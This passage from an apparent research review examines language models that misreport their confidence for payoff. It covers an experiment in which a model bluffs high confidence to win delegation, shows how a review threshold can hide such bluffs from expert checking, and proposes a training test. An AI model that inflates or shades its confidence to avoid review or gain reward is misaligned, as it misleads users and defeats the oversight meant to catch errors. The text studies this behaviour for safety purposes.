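Overconfidence doubled, but higher reported confidence accounts for only about a third of the increase. The rest comes from a drop in accuracy, which Arghal and colleagues could not explain. They tried shortening the game prompt, lifting its length limit and removing the instruction to reason, and accuracy fell each time. The loss of discrimination is the stronger result because it doesn't depend on why accuracy fell. In the game, 56% of the reports were exactly 1.0, so they gave a user much less information about which answers to trust.

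Misreports of this kind harm even a sceptical user. Arghal and colleagues calculate that, in the version with known chances, the model's reports would lose a trusting user 68% of what they could gain by delegating to an honest agent. About 71% of that loss comes from information missing from the reports, so even a user who knew exactly how the model bluffed could not recover that part. The calculation covers two rounds and assumes that the agent always bluffs in the second, which the experiment did not test.

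These results show that a model can work out which misreport would increase its payoff and then make it, but not that training would teach it to do so. The prompt told the model to maximise its payoff, called it "strategic" and explained that a strategic agent's report need not be true, so the model was partly following instructions. The study used only one model, with a formula in place of the user. Bluffing on hard tasks also varied with the prompt's wording, from 56% to 86% across the five prompts with a reported rate, and the headline figure comes from the prompt that produced the least bluffing. Researchers disagree about whether training makes models pursue reward. If it does, such a model might behave this way without being told to.

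A bluff is also more likely to be exposed under delegation than under expert review. In the game, a high report leads the user to delegate and see the result. Under a review threshold, a high report keeps the expert from checking, so the bluff may never be discovered. The risk of exposure is the game's only restraint on misreporting, and it is weaker under review. A proper score would add another restraint, but not a complete one. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) prove in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* that when a scored report also decides whether an agent gets approval, the approval rule that is best for the decision maker gives the agent a reason to misreport, much as a review fee does.

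### Experiments with help in the training loop

A brief search of recent preprints found no experiment that uses a reward to train a model's stated confidence and also has an expert change the scored answer when the model reports low confidence, though some experiments are similar. The predictions above about policy gradients therefore rest on theory and on Hudson's small networks.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging On-Device and Cloud LLMs for Collaborative Reasoning*, used a policy gradient to train small models that can call a larger one for help. The small model earns a reward for solving a problem alone, and a smaller reward if it asks for help and the larger model gets the answer right. If the rewards were 1 and 0.5 and the larger model were right 95% of the time, asking for help would earn more on average whenever the small model's own chance of being right was below 47.5%.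 As in the opening example, the small model gets credit for the help it brings in, but it asks for help directly and doesn't state a confidence level that could be false.

Their training method had to guard against collapse, in which the small model either always calls the larger model or never does. They limited how often it could make these calls and chose training problems that kept giving it useful feedback on both choices. A reward that depends on review could collapse in the same way, with every report landing on one side of the threshold.

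*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains stated confidence and takes thresholds into account. It rewards each report according to which answers the reports would select from a whole set, instead of scoring each report alone. This let the model handle more questions at a low error rate, and its confidence scores became more finely graded. But no expert corrects the answers that fall below a threshold, so the reports don't affect whether the scored answers are right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju taught escalation with worked examples, which gave their model no chance to discover a misreport that earned more.

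The missing experiment would take fairly few resources to run on questions with an answer key. A program that corrects most of the answers it reviews could stand in for the expert. A researcher could train two copies of a model with the same policy gradient and the same threshold, scoring the first copy's answers before correction and the second's after. If the theory is right, the second copy's reports should cluster just below the threshold, even for answers it gets right 80% of the time. It should keep reporting high confidence only for answers it nearly always gets right.
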